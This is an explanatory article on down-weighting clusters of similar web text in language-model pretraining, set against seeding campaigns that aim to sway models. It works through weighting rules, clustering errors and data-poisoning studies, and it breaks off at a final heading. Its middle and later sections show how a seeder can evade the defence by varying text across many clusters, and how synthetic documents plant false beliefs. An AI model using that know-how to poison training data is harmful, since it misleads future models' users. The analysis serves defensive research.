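# Down-weighting large clusters of similar text in training data, and what language models lose about how common views are

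## Repeated narratives in training text and the reason to limit them

Large language models learn mostly from web pages, so anyone who publishes on the open web can slightly affect future models, and anyone who publishes the same story on thousands of pages may affect them more. Developers can limit this effect by *down-weighting*, which means grouping pages that tell the same story and making each page in a large group count for less in training. But a story can also fill many pages because many people believe it. The number of pages then carries information about how common the view is, and down-weighting loses some of that information.

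A *narrative cluster* is a group of documents that make the same claims or tell the same story, whatever their wording. A *seeder* is a person or organisation that publishes many documents to influence models trained on web text.

### How a model learns from web text

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of a model's training. A developer collects an enormous number of documents and splits them into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Much of the text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Each monthly release holds roughly 2 billion items, according to *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit by DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council.

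The model's task is to predict each token from the tokens before it. At every position it gives a probability to each possible next token, and the training program computes a penalty, called the loss, from the probability of the token that really came next. For a document of T tokens the loss is

loss = −(1/T) · Σ log p(token t | all earlier tokens)

A token with probability 0.5 has a loss of about 0.7, and one with probability 0.01 has a loss of about 4.6. The program then shifts the model's parameters slightly to lower the loss. This procedure doesn't check whether a document is true, or whether its author has already published it elsewhere under another name. A claim on a thousand pages shifts the parameters a thousand times per pass through the data, compared with once for a claim on a single page. Pretraining produces a *base model*, which developers then turn into an assistant through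 instruction tuning and similar steps.

It is less clear whether a thousand *different* wordings add up in the same way. In *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) took 1,000 educational web texts and altered each one by scrambling characters, dropping words or translating it into Chinese, French or German. They then compared how the original and the altered version would each shift a model's parameters. In weak models, the shifts depended mostly on surface features such as the language of the text. As models became more capable, a text and its translation shifted the parameters in more similar directions, so rewordings acted more like exact copies. The effect is presumably weaker for independent retellings of a story, because they don't match sentence by sentence as a text and its translation do.

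### Seeding campaigns

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, distinguish two aims that someone seeding text into training data may have. One is to damage the model itself. The other is to reach the model's future users by getting it to repeat particular claims, narratives or recommendations. Down-weighting addresses the second aim.

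The best-known suspected case is the Pravda network, a collection of pro-Kremlin websites. It published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, by a count from the American Sunlight Project that appears in Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). DFRLab found 37 articles from the network in Common Crawl in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 in English a year later. That is still a tiny part of the archive, and a page in the archive is not yet a page in anyone's training set, because developers filter heavily. Nearly 10,000 archived pages from another Russian operation left no text that DFRLab could get a large Meta model to recite. (This is weak evidence that the pages had no effect, since a model can absorb a claim without being able to recite the page.)

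Some seeders work openly and without hostile intent. Aaron Silverbook ran an openly funded project to change how web text portrays AI systems. In *Flood the internet with stories about AI being nice*, he guessed that the web holds about a billion words of fiction about AI and that the AI misbehaves in about 70% of it. Models might form their idea of an AI's character from such stories. Since a chatbot can write a 100,000-word book for a few dollars, he estimated that about $7,000 would double the supply of friendly AI fiction. The project later produced 5,000 novels about a helpful, harmless AI, and its total output reached about a billion tokens.

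Any defence has to take into account how the novels were produced. *Silicon Morality Plays*, the project's first progress report, explains that the author supplied plot outlines, about 2,000 from chatbot summaries of popular older fiction and 3,000 from a collection called WikiPlots, with three random story conventions added to each. The plots and wording changed while the message stayed the same. A similar appeal, *Make the Future Non-Human Beings Deserve*, asks members of the public to generate stories from their own prompts so that the texts vary enough. Researchers work in the same way. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) generated, for each of 2,671 test scenarios, an average of about 2,800 documents in which an AI behaves well and as many in which it behaves badly. The documents ranged from news articles to lecture transcripts and film summaries, and the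 study found that such text changes how models behave.

Varying the stories can make seeding less effective. The project's second report, *Special Persona Training*, suggests that its stories are too repetitive for people to enjoy but not nearly repetitive enough to train a model well. But more repetition would also make the stories easier to detect.

### How developers find repeated text

Developers already remove a lot of repetition from training data. *FineWeb2* (2025), which describes a multilingual web corpus, defines deduplication as removing highly similar documents to make training more efficient and models better. The simplest method computes a short fingerprint, or hash, of each document and keeps one document per fingerprint. *CuraWeb* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used this method on twelve years of Common Crawl and reduced 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion. *What's In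 My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) found that about half the documents in RedPajama, a widely used training corpus, were duplicates.

A hash misses copies that differ by a single comma, so most pipelines add a method called MinHash. It breaks each document into overlapping runs of words and condenses them into a list of values called a signature. The chance that two signatures agree at any one position equals s, the fraction of the two documents' distinct runs that appear in both. *FineWeb2* uses runs of five words and 14 buckets of eight signature values, and it counts a pair as a match if all eight values agree in at least one bucket. The chance of a match is then 1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴, which is about 77% for s = 0.75, about 5% for s = 0.5, and less than one in 25,000 for s = 0.2. Two people who tell the same story in their own words share very few runs of five words, so MinHash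 almost never matches their accounts. Newer pipelines do not change this. The one in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, follows MinHash with a comparison of token order, which can only remove matches.

Graf and colleagues found the same limit when they simulated inserting short texts into other people's web pages. Document-level deduplication did not change how much of the inserted text survived, presumably because the surrounding pages all differed.

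Developers use embeddings to group texts by meaning. An embedding is a list of several hundred numbers that a model computes from a text, so that texts with related meanings get lists that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures this and is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and near 0 when they are unrelated.

*SemDeDup* (Abbas, Tirumala and colleagues, 2023) sets out the procedure that later work mostly follows. It embeds every document and clusters the embeddings with k-means, an algorithm that places k centres among them, then repeatedly assigns each document to its nearest centre and moves each centre to the average of its documents. For text, the paper used 11,000 centres. Within each cluster, the method compares all pairs, treats any pair with a similarity above 1 − ε as duplicates, and keeps one document from each set of duplicates. Comparing only within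 clusters reduces the number of comparisons for n documents from the order of n² to about n²/k.

### Copies, narratives and topics

The choice of ε determines what kind of group results. Abbas and colleagues found near-identical items at a very small ε, altered versions of the same source at a somewhat larger one, and items that only showed the same concept at a still larger one. For text, it helps to give three kinds of group separate names.

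*Near-identical copies* repeat one text, such as a short story about a loyal AI that appears on 500 websites with different banners. A *narrative cluster* would be 500 separately written stories in which the AI proves loyal. A *topic group* includes everything about the loyalty of AI, including essays that deny it. Down-weighting to defend against seeders targets narrative clusters. If it targeted only copies, a seeder could avoid it by using a chatbot to write many different versions. If it targeted topics, it would reduce the weight of the seeder's pages and the pages that contradict them equally, leaving the balance between them unchanged.

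Most published tests concern copies or topics. *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counts passages as repeats only if they are identical after numbers such as dates and prices are masked. The most frequent repeats are page templates, navigation menus, copyright notices and advertisements. On inspection, the semantic clusters of Li and colleagues mainly contained templates, such as tax calculators for different jurisdictions, and the same page crawled at different dates, rather than narratives. At a later stage, Li and colleagues also sample less from dense regions of meaning, using about 49,000 k-means clusters for 6.4 billion documents. These clusters average about 130,000 documents each, which is the scale of a topic. Gains in model quality from such work therefore apply to narrative clusters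 only by analogy, at best.

The gap exists partly because narrative clusters are hard to build. Embeddings capture a text's topic much better than its claims. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) notes that "I go to school" and "I do not go to school" receive very similar embeddings, and *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval* (2026) reports that arguments for and against a claim are hard to tell apart mainly because they share vocabulary. Even texts with very similar embeddings may not be duplicates. Using GPT-4o as the judge, Li and colleagues found that 37.5% of pairs with a similarity of 0.99 or more were false matches, as were 85% of pairs between 0.90 and 0.92. They lowered these rates to 28% and 44% by discarding a document only if it had several similar neighbours.

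The closest work to narrative clustering at scale is on news. In *Tracking the Takes and Trajectories of English-Language News Narratives*, Hanley, Okabe and Durumeric (2025) collected 29 million articles from 4,076 websites over 18 months, split them into 428 million passages of at most 100 words, and grouped the passages' embeddings into 146,212 stories. These stories are narrower than themes. For example, a politician's entry into a presidential race and a rival's overtaking him in the polls are two stories. In a check of 30 clusters, about 99% of the passages were in the right cluster. But a single story can contain opposite opinions, so they needed another model to label each passage as for, against or neutral towards a target such as vaccines. A defence against seeders would need both steps, and the second would have to make finer distinctions, because two pages can both oppose a vaccine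 while making different claims about it.

### Pages and people

Even if a developer could form narrative clusters reliably, the size of a cluster could be read as a view's *page share*, the fraction of documents on a question that express it, or as its *holder share*, the fraction of people in a population who hold it.

Page share and holder share can differ widely. Suppose ten readers comment on a local news story about a new parking scheme. Nine write one comment each in favour, and the tenth writes 21 against. If each comment counts as a page, opposition has a page share of 70% but a holder share of only 10% among the commenters. *Disproportionate Voices* (2025) reports that activity in real comment sections is also highly skewed, with most users posting only once or twice. People who write nothing distort the page share further. Zhao, Yang and Bernstein (2025), in *Mapping the Spiral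 of Silence*, surveyed members of online communities and found that 72.1% of those who believed themselves in the minority stayed silent.

So page counts are a poor measure of how many people hold a view, even when nobody is seeding a narrative. They still carry some information, and some developers use it. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), a corpus of European Portuguese, keeps one document from each cluster of near-copies and gives it a higher weight if the cluster was large, because size suggests how much content the document represents. It also caps the weight for very large clusters, since they are likely to be spam or boilerplate. That assumption is reasonable for near-copies, but a very large cluster of documents that share a narrative may be either spam or a view that most people hold.

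Limiting such clusters could harm a model in three ways. It could worsen calibration, which here means how closely the probabilities a model gives to different answers match the shares of pages that give those answers in the unweighted text. It could also reduce the model's *prevalence knowledge*, its ability to report how widespread a view is, which is distinct from the answer it would give to the question itself. Finally, it could weaken factual recall. Thousands of pages that give the same date for the same battle are also a narrative cluster, and if the date appears less often in training, the model may recall it less reliably.

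### A disputed question with three claims

In this example, the web contains three claims about one disputed question. Two are genuine views published by many independent authors, with 90,000 pages supporting view A and 10,000 supporting view B. A single seeder has published another 20,000 pages that make claim S, each worded differently. All the pages are about equally long, and each supports only one claim. We also assume that the grouping works perfectly, so A, B and S each form one narrative cluster. The page counts don't show how many people hold A or B, and S may have no believers.

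## Rules for weighting a cluster by its size

The *effective count* of a cluster is the number of documents it counts as after weighting. If a cluster holds n documents and has an effective count of m, each document has a weight of m/n. The cluster's share of the training text on a question is m divided by the sum of the effective counts of all clusters on that question. A weighting rule is a formula that gives m for any n.

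### From full weight to a single document

The table applies five rules to the example above.

| Rule | Formula | Effective counts of A / B / S | Shares of A / B / S |
|---|---|---|---|
| No weighting | m = n | 90,000 / 10,000 / 20,000 | 75.0% / 8.3% / 16.7% |
| Power, α = 0.5 | m = n^α | 300 / 100 / 141 | 55.4% / 18.5% / 26.1% |
| Logarithm | m = 1 + ln n | 12.4 / 10.2 / 10.9 | 37.0% / 30.5% / 32.5% |
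| Cap, K = 1,000 | m = min(n, K) | 1,000 / 1,000 / 1,000 | 33.3% each |
| Keep one | m = 1 | 1 / 1 / 1 | 33.3% each |

The power rule counts a cluster of n documents as n^α documents, with α between 0 and 1. At α = 1 it changes nothing, and at α = 0 every cluster counts as one document. At α = 0.5 a cluster counts as the square root of its size, so A, which is nine times as large as B, counts three times as much. A ratio of r between two clusters becomes r^α, however large the clusters are. As long as α is above 0, larger clusters still count for more, and anyone who knows α can recover the original ratios from the weighted ones, by squaring them when α = 0.5.

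The logarithm also keeps the order, but how much it shrinks a ratio depends on the sizes involved. Two clusters of nine pages and one page get effective counts of 3.2 and 1. Clusters of 90,000 and 10,000 pages, which have the same ratio, get 12.4 and 10.2. Doubling any cluster adds only 0.69 to its effective count, so the three claims get almost equal effective counts.

A cap leaves clusters of up to K documents unchanged and counts every larger one as K documents. This removes size differences above K, so the result depends heavily on the choice of K. In the example, K = 50,000 gives A 62.5%, B 12.5% and S 25.0%. At K = 15,000, A and S tie at 37.5% each and B has 25.0%. At any K up to 10,000, the three shares are equal, and the weighted text no longer shows which claim had the most pages. Keeping one document per cluster is a cap with K = 1.

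The table orders the rules by how strongly they even out the clusters. Ordering them by how much text they leave would give a different sequence, because the logarithm leaves the equivalent of about 34 pages on the question and the cap leaves 3,000. The amount of text left matters because a page that belongs to no cluster counts as one document under all five rules. Under the logarithm, 90,000 pages in favour of A weigh about as much as a dozen unrelated pages.

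Sublinear weights and caps have older precedents in settings where the groups are easy to define. XLM-R, a multilingual model that Facebook released in 2019, drew text in each language with a probability proportional to that language's share of the corpus raised to a power below 1. Lower exponents helped the languages with little text and somewhat reduced accuracy in those with a lot. MetaCLIP, Meta's 2023 recipe for collecting captioned images, matched captions to a long list of concepts and capped the number of images per concept. Neither case involved a dispute. Giving Swahili more weight relative to English doesn't change the claims in the English text, whereas giving B more weight relative to A changes which answer dominates.

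### Deleting, sampling and scaling the loss

A developer can give each document in a cluster of n a weight of m/n in three ways. The first is to delete documents before training until m remain. The second is to keep the whole cluster and sample from it, so that each document has an m/n chance of appearing in any one pass through the data. The third is to train on every document but multiply its loss by m/n, so that each one changes the parameters less.

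Deletion, sampling and loss scaling give a cluster the same pull on the model at any given moment, averaged over the random choices, but they differ in which pages the model trains on. Under the square-root rule, deletion leaves 300 of the 90,000 pages for A, so the model never trains on an argument that appears only in the other 89,700. Sampling has the same effect if training makes a single pass, but over several passes it draws a different 300 or so pages each time. Loss scaling keeps all 90,000 pages at 1/300 of their normal weight. This preserves the variety, but training has to process 120,000 pages on the question to get the effect of 541.

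Sampling and loss weights can also cancel each other out. Kim, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *Clustering-Based Balanced Sampling and Allocation with Data Parallelism for High-Performance Fine-Tuning*, group training texts by the direction in which each would shift the model's parameters, and then draw equally from every group, as in the bottom row of the table. They then multiply each group's contribution by its original size times the number of groups, divided by the total number of texts. For the three claims, the multipliers would be 2.25, 0.25 and 0.5, which turn equal thirds back into 75.0%, 8.3% and 16.7%. They aim to represent every group in each training step without changing the overall distribution. A cluster's effective count therefore depends on the loss weights as well as the sampling.

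Training runs usually have a fixed budget of tokens, and down-weighting frees part of it. A cap of 1,000 reduces the example from 120,000 pages to 3,000. The simplest response is to train for fewer steps. Abbas and colleagues found that language models did worse after one pass over a pruned set than after one pass over the full set, as expected with less training. With further passes over the pruned set, the models caught up using 10–15% less computation than the full set needed.

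In *D4*, Tirumala, Simig and colleagues (2023) compared repeated text with new text. They trained models of 1.3 billion parameters on 40 billion tokens and measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, on text from outside the web crawl. Lower values are better. Training on 40 billion randomly chosen tokens gave 16.27, training twice on a random 20 billion gave 16.39, and training twice on 20 billion selected by their own method gave 16.10. In their main experiments they avoided repetition by starting from a larger corpus and keeping only part of it, for example a quarter of the documents in a corpus four times the size of the token budget.

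The effect of weighting also depends on how the developer replaces the text it removes. Training on a capped corpus twice doesn't change the shares, but it doubles the model's exposure to each claim, so a claim capped at 1,000 documents appears 2,000 times in training. A larger source corpus adds pages to A, B and S, so the developer must apply the cap again. If all three clusters quadruple in size, the power rule with α = 0.5 doubles each effective count and doesn't change the shares, while the logarithm brings the shares slightly closer together.

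### Four methods from 2023 and 2024

The following methods are old by the field's standards. Their developers tested them on language models of at most about 7 billion parameters, mainly to make training more efficient or models more accurate. They are still useful examples because each turns a cluster's size into a weight in a different way.

*SemDeDup* applies the keep-one rule by keeping the document in each set of duplicates that is least similar to the centre of the surrounding k-means cluster. That choice seems to matter little for accuracy. In tests on images, models scored 66.9% whether the method kept the least similar item or a random one, and 66.7% when it kept the most similar.

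The similarity threshold, which sets how similar two documents must be to count as duplicates, matters more. Abbas and colleagues set it by hand to reach a target dataset size, running the method on a tenth of the clusters with two trial thresholds and interpolating between the results. For a narrative cluster, the effective count is the number of separate duplicate sets it falls into. That could be one if the tellings are close, or nearly n if every author writes differently.

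On C4, an English web corpus, small models trained on 80% of the text did as well as those trained on the 96% kept by an older near-duplicate filter. The removed text included templates in which only a place or a name changed and, at looser thresholds, many advertisements for Nike shoes. NVIDIA's documentation for semantic deduplication still lists essentially the same steps, ending with one representative per group.

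D4 begins with SemDeDup and keeps 75% of the documents. It then clusters the remaining documents again, because dense lumps of templated text attract k-means centres and distort the first clustering. In each new cluster, it first discards the documents closest to the centre, which are the most typical. The best configuration kept a third of the documents at this stage, or a quarter of the original corpus. D4 has no formula linking n to m, but when many pages tell a story in much the same way, it removes the standard version and keeps the unusual ones.

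Tirumala and colleagues found that a model with 6.7 billion parameters reached the baseline's perplexity in about 20% fewer training steps and gained about 2% in average accuracy on 16 tasks. Perplexity on held-out samples of ordinary web text got worse, which they traced to those samples lying close to the training data, in regions the selection had thinned out. They considered such samples a poor test of general ability, and the other results support that view. But the worse score is a drawback for anyone who cares how well a model reflects what is common on the web.

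He, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *SoftDedup*, delete nothing and build no clusters. They first train an n-gram model, a simple statistical model that predicts each token from the few before it (here three), on the entire corpus. The commonness p of a document is the geometric mean of the probabilities that this model gives to its tokens. The documents are then sorted by commonness into segments, 20 in the main experiments, and the sampling weight of a segment is

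W = C · (1/p)^T

where p is the commonness at that segment's quantile, C is a constant that makes the weights sum to one, and T sets how steeply they fall. In the main experiments the rarest segment had about ten times the weight of the most common one. Models of 1.3 billion parameters averaged 38.6% on 12 tasks with this weighting, compared with 36.8% without it and 37.4% after MinHash deduplication.

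SoftDedup is a mild defence against seeded pages because its tenfold limit means they can lose at most nine-tenths of their weight relative to the rarest text in the corpus. Once they are all in the lowest-weighted segment, publishing twice as many roughly doubles their total weight. Commonness also measures wording rather than content, so a page full of stock phrases gets a low weight even if nobody else makes its claim, and an oddly worded retelling of a very common story gets a high one.

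*Balanced Data Sampling for Language Model Training with Clustering* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes ClusterClip, which embeds the documents, groups them with k-means and gives every cluster the same chance of supplying the next text. To keep small clusters from repeating too often, it drops a cluster once the model has read its documents five times. The method therefore caps large clusters and also raises the weight of small ones, up to five times their size. If each of the three claims formed its own cluster and the budget allowed 120,000 page readings, each claim would get 40,000. The model would read every page for B four times and every page for S twice, but it would read fewer than half of the pages for A.

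The results were good on average but varied by test. Shao and colleagues continued training Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on mathematical text. Compared with random sampling, ClusterClip raised accuracy from 6.5% to 7.9% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and from 48.8% to 51.1% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, fell from 25.6% to 24.8%. In a separate fine-tuning experiment with another model, GSM8K accuracy fell by more, from 61.5% to 58.7%, while scores on the other tests rose.

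Shao and colleagues balanced topics, so none of this shows what happens when a developer balances narratives. They divided about 2.7 million mathematical documents into 100 clusters, an average of about 27,000 each. Pages for A, B and S would mostly land in one such cluster, so their shares would stay as they were.

The sampling step in *CuraWeb*, from 2026, has the same limitation, but it also depends on the value of each document's content. Li and colleagues give each document a diversity score, which is low in crowded clusters and high in clusters far from the others. They combine this with a value score, weighting value at 0.6 and diversity at 0.4. A document in a crowded cluster can therefore offset its low diversity score if the scoring model rates it as informative and well reasoned.

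### A rule that keeps fewer copies of very common text

Under the five rules in the table, a larger cluster never ends up with a smaller effective count than a smaller one. Wang and colleagues, a team at Tencent, use a rule that breaks this pattern. It applies to identical passages rather than narratives. If a passage occurs C times in the corpus, the rule starts from

g(C) = C · (1 − 1/N)^(C−1)

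The formula describes a side effect of an older technique. Searching a whole corpus for repeated strings takes a lot of computation, so developers often split the corpus into N shards and search each one separately. Suppose a passage has C copies, which fall into shards at random, and the program deletes every copy in any shard that holds two or more. A copy then survives only if the other C − 1 copies all land in other shards, which happens with probability (1 − 1/N)^(C−1). Multiplying by C gives the expected number of survivors. Wang and colleagues now count copies across the whole corpus, so they no longer need the shards, but they kept the curve and adjust N to change its shape.

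They chose N = 100/3, which makes the term in brackets 0.97. The formula then keeps 1.9 of two copies, 7.6 of ten, and about 12 of 33, which is the peak. It keeps about five of 100 copies, and less than one of 170 or more. The fraction kept falls as the cluster grows, as it does under the power rule, but here the number kept also falls once a cluster has more than 33 copies. A sentence that appears 100 times in the corpus can end up rarer in the training text than one that appears 33 times.

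Several adjustments follow. The final number of copies for a passage of L characters is

T = 1 + (g(C) − 1) · max(0, 1 − L/512)

rounded up, with a minimum of one. For a passage of 256 characters this gives seven copies out of 33 and three out of 100, and any passage of 512 characters or more keeps a single copy. The program also leaves a passage in place if deleting it, together with any neighbouring passages marked for deletion, would remove fewer than 100 characters from the page. More copies can therefore survive than the formula allows.

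The falling curve makes sense for web text because the most frequent passages are mostly templates, whereas Wang and colleagues found quotations and ordinary paragraphs among those with only a few copies. The rule also did somewhat better on benchmarks than keeping one copy of everything. But it could turn a majority into a minority if applied to narratives. If one view had 100 pages and its rival had 33, the formula would raise the rival's share from 25% to 72%. A, B and S all have far more than 170 pages, so each would drop to one document.

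### When the clusters are wrong

All these shares assume that each claim forms exactly one cluster. Without weighting, clustering mistakes don't change the shares, because every page counts as one document whichever cluster it is in. Under the power rule, the logarithm, the cap and the keep-one rule, merging two large clusters lowers their combined effective count, and splitting a large cluster raises its total effective count.

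A loose similarity threshold tends to merge opposed views, because embeddings mostly reflect the topic. Chains of matches make this worse. As He and colleagues describe, deduplication programs commonly group three documents together if the first matches the second and the second matches the third, even if the first and third have little in common. A page that quotes both sides of a dispute could link documents from opposite sides in this way.

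A strict threshold tends to split a single view, because independent authors give different reasons and examples for it. *SemDeDup* can split a view at any threshold, because it compares documents only within a k-means cluster and misses similar pages that fall in different clusters. Abbas and colleagues note that using fewer, larger clusters reduces this risk but requires more comparisons.

| Clustering | Shares of A / B / S, power rule with α = 0.5 | Shares of A / B / S, cap of 1,000 |
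|---|---|---|
| Correct | 55.4% / 18.5% / 26.1% | 33.3% / 33.3% / 33.3% |
| A and B merged | 62.2% / 6.9% / 30.9% | 45.0% / 5.0% / 50.0% |
| A split into nine equal clusters | 78.8% / 8.8% / 12.4% | 81.8% / 9.1% / 9.1% |

If A and B merge, they have to share one effective count, which they divide in proportion to their pages. Under the cap, the seeder's claim rises from a third of the text to half without a single new page. B falls to 5%, which is less than it had before any weighting. Under the keep-one rule, only one page survives from the two views together, and a random choice would make it a page for B one time in ten. (*SemDeDup* might choose B more often than that. It keeps the page farthest from the centre, and the many pages for A pull the centre towards themselves.)

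Splitting has the opposite effect. If a view breaks into k equal clusters, its effective count grows by a factor of k^(1−α) under the power rule, which is 3 for nine clusters and α = 0.5. Under a cap it grows by the full factor of k, as long as each part still has at least K pages. With A in nine parts, both rules give it a larger share than it had without any weighting, even though A is the largest and the rules are meant to restrain large clusters. The same would happen to S if the seeder's 20,000 pages fell into 20 clusters of 1,000, because the cap would not remove any of them.

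The Tencent rule is especially sensitive to how clusters are split because, past a certain size, it keeps fewer passages from a larger cluster. It keeps about five of 99 identical short passages, but about 37 if small differences in wording divide them into three groups of 33.

No single threshold avoids both errors, and a threshold that works for one embedding model may not suit another. Li and colleagues compared four embedding models on pairs of documents with similarities between 0.90 and 1.00, and found that the same value meant very different degrees of resemblance. One model produced more than 40% false matches even among highly similar pairs. They use a points system so that a document is discarded only if it has several similar neighbours. A neighbour with a similarity of 0.99 or more counts for eight points, one between 0.98 and 0.99 for seven, and so on down to two points for a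 similarity between 0.90 and 0.92. The program deletes a document only when its total exceeds ten. This protects a page that resembles only one other, but a page about a widely covered story has many neighbours and collects points quickly. The false-match rates concern only whether two documents were duplicates, so they don't show how often the method would group pages that take opposite sides.

A second model that labels each page's position, like the one Hanley and colleagues used for news, could separate A from B after a merger. Its mistakes would affect B, the smaller view, more than A. Suppose it wrongly assigns 5% of A's pages to B. A's cluster loses only 4,500 of its 90,000 pages, but B's grows to 14,500, of which 31% argue for A. With a cap of 1,000, the text on the question would then be 43.7% for A, 23.0% for B and 33.3% for S, even though the three clusters have equal weight.

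## What weighting does to a seeder's influence

A seeder's *dose* is the amount of its text that a model trains on. The *absolute dose* is the number of documents or tokens, and the *relative dose* is the seeder's share of the text on the question. Before weighting, claim S has an absolute dose of 20,000 pages and a relative dose of 16.7%. The power rule with α = 0.5 cuts the absolute dose to the equivalent of 141 documents but raises the relative dose to 26.1%. A cap of 1,000 documents cuts the absolute dose to 1,000 and raises the relative dose to 33.3%. Whether either rule weakens the seeder therefore depends on which kind of dose determines what a model learns.

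### One cluster per claim

The power rule raises the ratio between two clusters to the power α. When α = 0.5, the ratio of S to A rises from 0.22 to 0.47, so S more than doubles its weight relative to A. Raising a positive number to a power between 0 and 1 moves it towards 1, so ratios below 1 rise and ratios above 1 fall. The rule therefore lowers the seeder's weight relative to A only if the seeder has published more pages than all of A's supporters together. S is twice the size of B, so the ratio of S to B falls from 2 to 1.41.

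With several rival claims, these gains and losses partly offset each other. The seeder's share of the text is the same with and without weighting when

n_S^(1−α) = Σ n_i / Σ n_i^α

where n_S is the number of seeded pages and the sums run over the sizes n_i of the rival clusters. For A and B with α = 0.5, the right-hand side is 100,000 / 400 = 250, so the break-even point is 250² = 62,500 pages. With fewer pages than that, the seeder gains share from the weighting. With a cap of 1,000, the break-even point is 50,000 pages, where S would have a third of the text either way.

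Both rules restrain a very large campaign. If the seeder published 900,000 pages, it would have 90% of the unweighted text on the question, but 70.3% under the power rule and 33.3% under the cap. Both rules also make extra pages less effective. To reach half of the text, the seeder needs 100,000 pages without weighting and 160,000 under the power rule. Under the cap, it can't reach half while its pages stay in one cluster. But if a seeder has a few thousand pages and a competing view fills tens of thousands, either rule increases the seeder's share relative to that view's.

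### Many clusters per claim

That result depends on A forming a single cluster, which is unlikely for a view with many independent supporters, because they give different reasons, describe different experiences and answer different objections. Suppose instead that A's 90,000 pages form 300 clusters of 300 pages each, while B stays in one cluster. The table gives the seeder's share of the text for different groupings.

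| Clusters for A and S | No weighting | Power rule, α = 0.5 | Cap of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A in 1, S in 1 | 16.7% | 26.1% | 33.3% |
| A in 300, S in 1 | 16.7% | 2.6% | 1.1% |
| A in 300, S in 100 | 16.7% | 21.1% | 18.0% |
| A in 1, S in 100 | 16.7% | 77.9% | 90.9% |

In the second row, the defence works as its supporters would hope. Each of A's clusters counts as 17.3 documents under the power rule, for a total of 5,196, while S still counts as 141. The cap doesn't reduce A's count, because none of its clusters reaches 1,000 pages.

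In the third row, the seeder's pages fall into 100 clusters of 200, and the weighting no longer protects against the seeder. Under the power rule, a page in a cluster of c pages has a weight of c^(α−1), which is 1/√c when α = 0.5. A page for A, in a cluster of 300, has a weight of 0.058. A page for S has a weight of 0.007 if all 20,000 are in one cluster, but 0.071 if they are in clusters of 200, which is slightly more than a genuine author's page has. In the fourth row, the seeder's pages are varied and the genuine pages are uniform, and the weighting makes the seeder's view the dominant one.

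All these rules give more weight to varied text than to repetitive text. But variety doesn't reliably indicate genuine support, because a seeder can write varied text. A small community that repeats one account of its own experience also looks much like a campaign. In the second row, B falls from 8.3% of the text to 1.8% under the power rule and 1.1% under the cap, because its 10,000 authors all tell the same story.

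Seeders may have reason to vary their text even where nobody down-weights it, and down-weighting would add to that incentive. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 40,000 synthetic documents that treated a false claim as true, for example that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F rather than 350°F. They changed how varied the documents were while keeping the number fixed. Greater variety hardly changed the model's answers to direct questions about the claim, but it made the model much more likely to rely on the claim in tasks that never mentioned it, such as estimating a bakery's maintenance budget.

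### How preference for a brand rises with the dose

These calculations give shares of text, and a model's answers need not change in proportion. Graf and colleagues measured the response directly. They trained models of five sizes from scratch on web text mixed with short passages that favoured Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna. The passages made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the training tokens. For each pair, they took 20 new statements that favoured the promoted name and recorded how often the model gave a statement a higher probability than the same statement with the two names swapped. Models trained without the passages preferred the promoted name 52–55% of the time.

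Every model trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so the same percentage means 20 times as much seeded text for the largest model as for the smallest. The table shows how much the base models' preference rose, in percentage points, with the approximate number of seeded tokens in brackets.

| Model size | 0.001% of tokens | 0.01% of tokens | 0.1% of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 (26,000) | 9.5 (260,000) | 18.6 (2.6 million) |
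| 150 million | 4.7 (60,000) | 16.0 (600,000) | 20.1 (6 million) |
| 260 million | 6.5 (104,000) | 15.1 (1 million) | 19.6 (10 million) |
| 709 million | 11.1 (284,000) | 17.6 (2.8 million) | 20.7 (28 million) |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 (520,000) | 18.7 (5.2 million) | 19.0 (52 million) |

Cutting the dose a hundredfold, from 0.1% to 0.001%, lowers the effect in the smallest model from 18.6 points to 3.0, a drop of 84%. In the largest model, the effect falls from 19.0 points to 11.2, a drop of 41%. The first tenfold cut, to 0.01%, accounts for only 0.3 points of that drop.

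The difference can be explained by the absolute number of seeded tokens. Ordered by that number, regardless of model size, the fifteen results lie close to one curve, which climbs until about 3 million tokens and then stays near 20 points. The largest model at 0.1% is well into the flat part, so a developer could remove nine-tenths of the seeded text and see no benefit. The smallest model at 0.1% is near the start of the flat part, so any large cut reduces the effect. The fit isn't perfect. For example, 600,000 tokens had more effect on the 150-million-parameter model than 520,000 had on the one with 1.3 billion. Model size and the amount of ordinary text also rise together in this experiment, so a larger model's ability to learn from fewer examples could be offsetting the dilution. Still, the number of seeded tokens predicts the results much better than their percentage does.

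Instruction tuning on text that contained no seeded passages removed most of the effect in the larger models. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, 2.3, 3.3 and 2.6 points remained at the three doses, from lowest to highest, so the hundredfold cut makes almost no difference after tuning. The smallest model kept 1.8, 5.5 and 7.4 points, so the cut still removes 5.6 points in that model. Most of the passages imitated a conversation between a user and an assistant. When Graf and colleagues removed the speaker labels, which left text closer to an ordinary web page, the largest base model's preference rose by 18.2 points at the highest dose, and tuning removed all of that increase.

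These results apply imperfectly to narrative clusters. Each model trained on only 40 different passages about its pair of rivals. If a passage is about 50 tokens long, even the lowest dose for the largest model repeats each one around 260 times, which is more like a set of copies than thousands of separate tellings. The models were also easy to sway on this question, because ordinary web text had left them almost indifferent between the two names.

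### Filters reduce the dose on both sides

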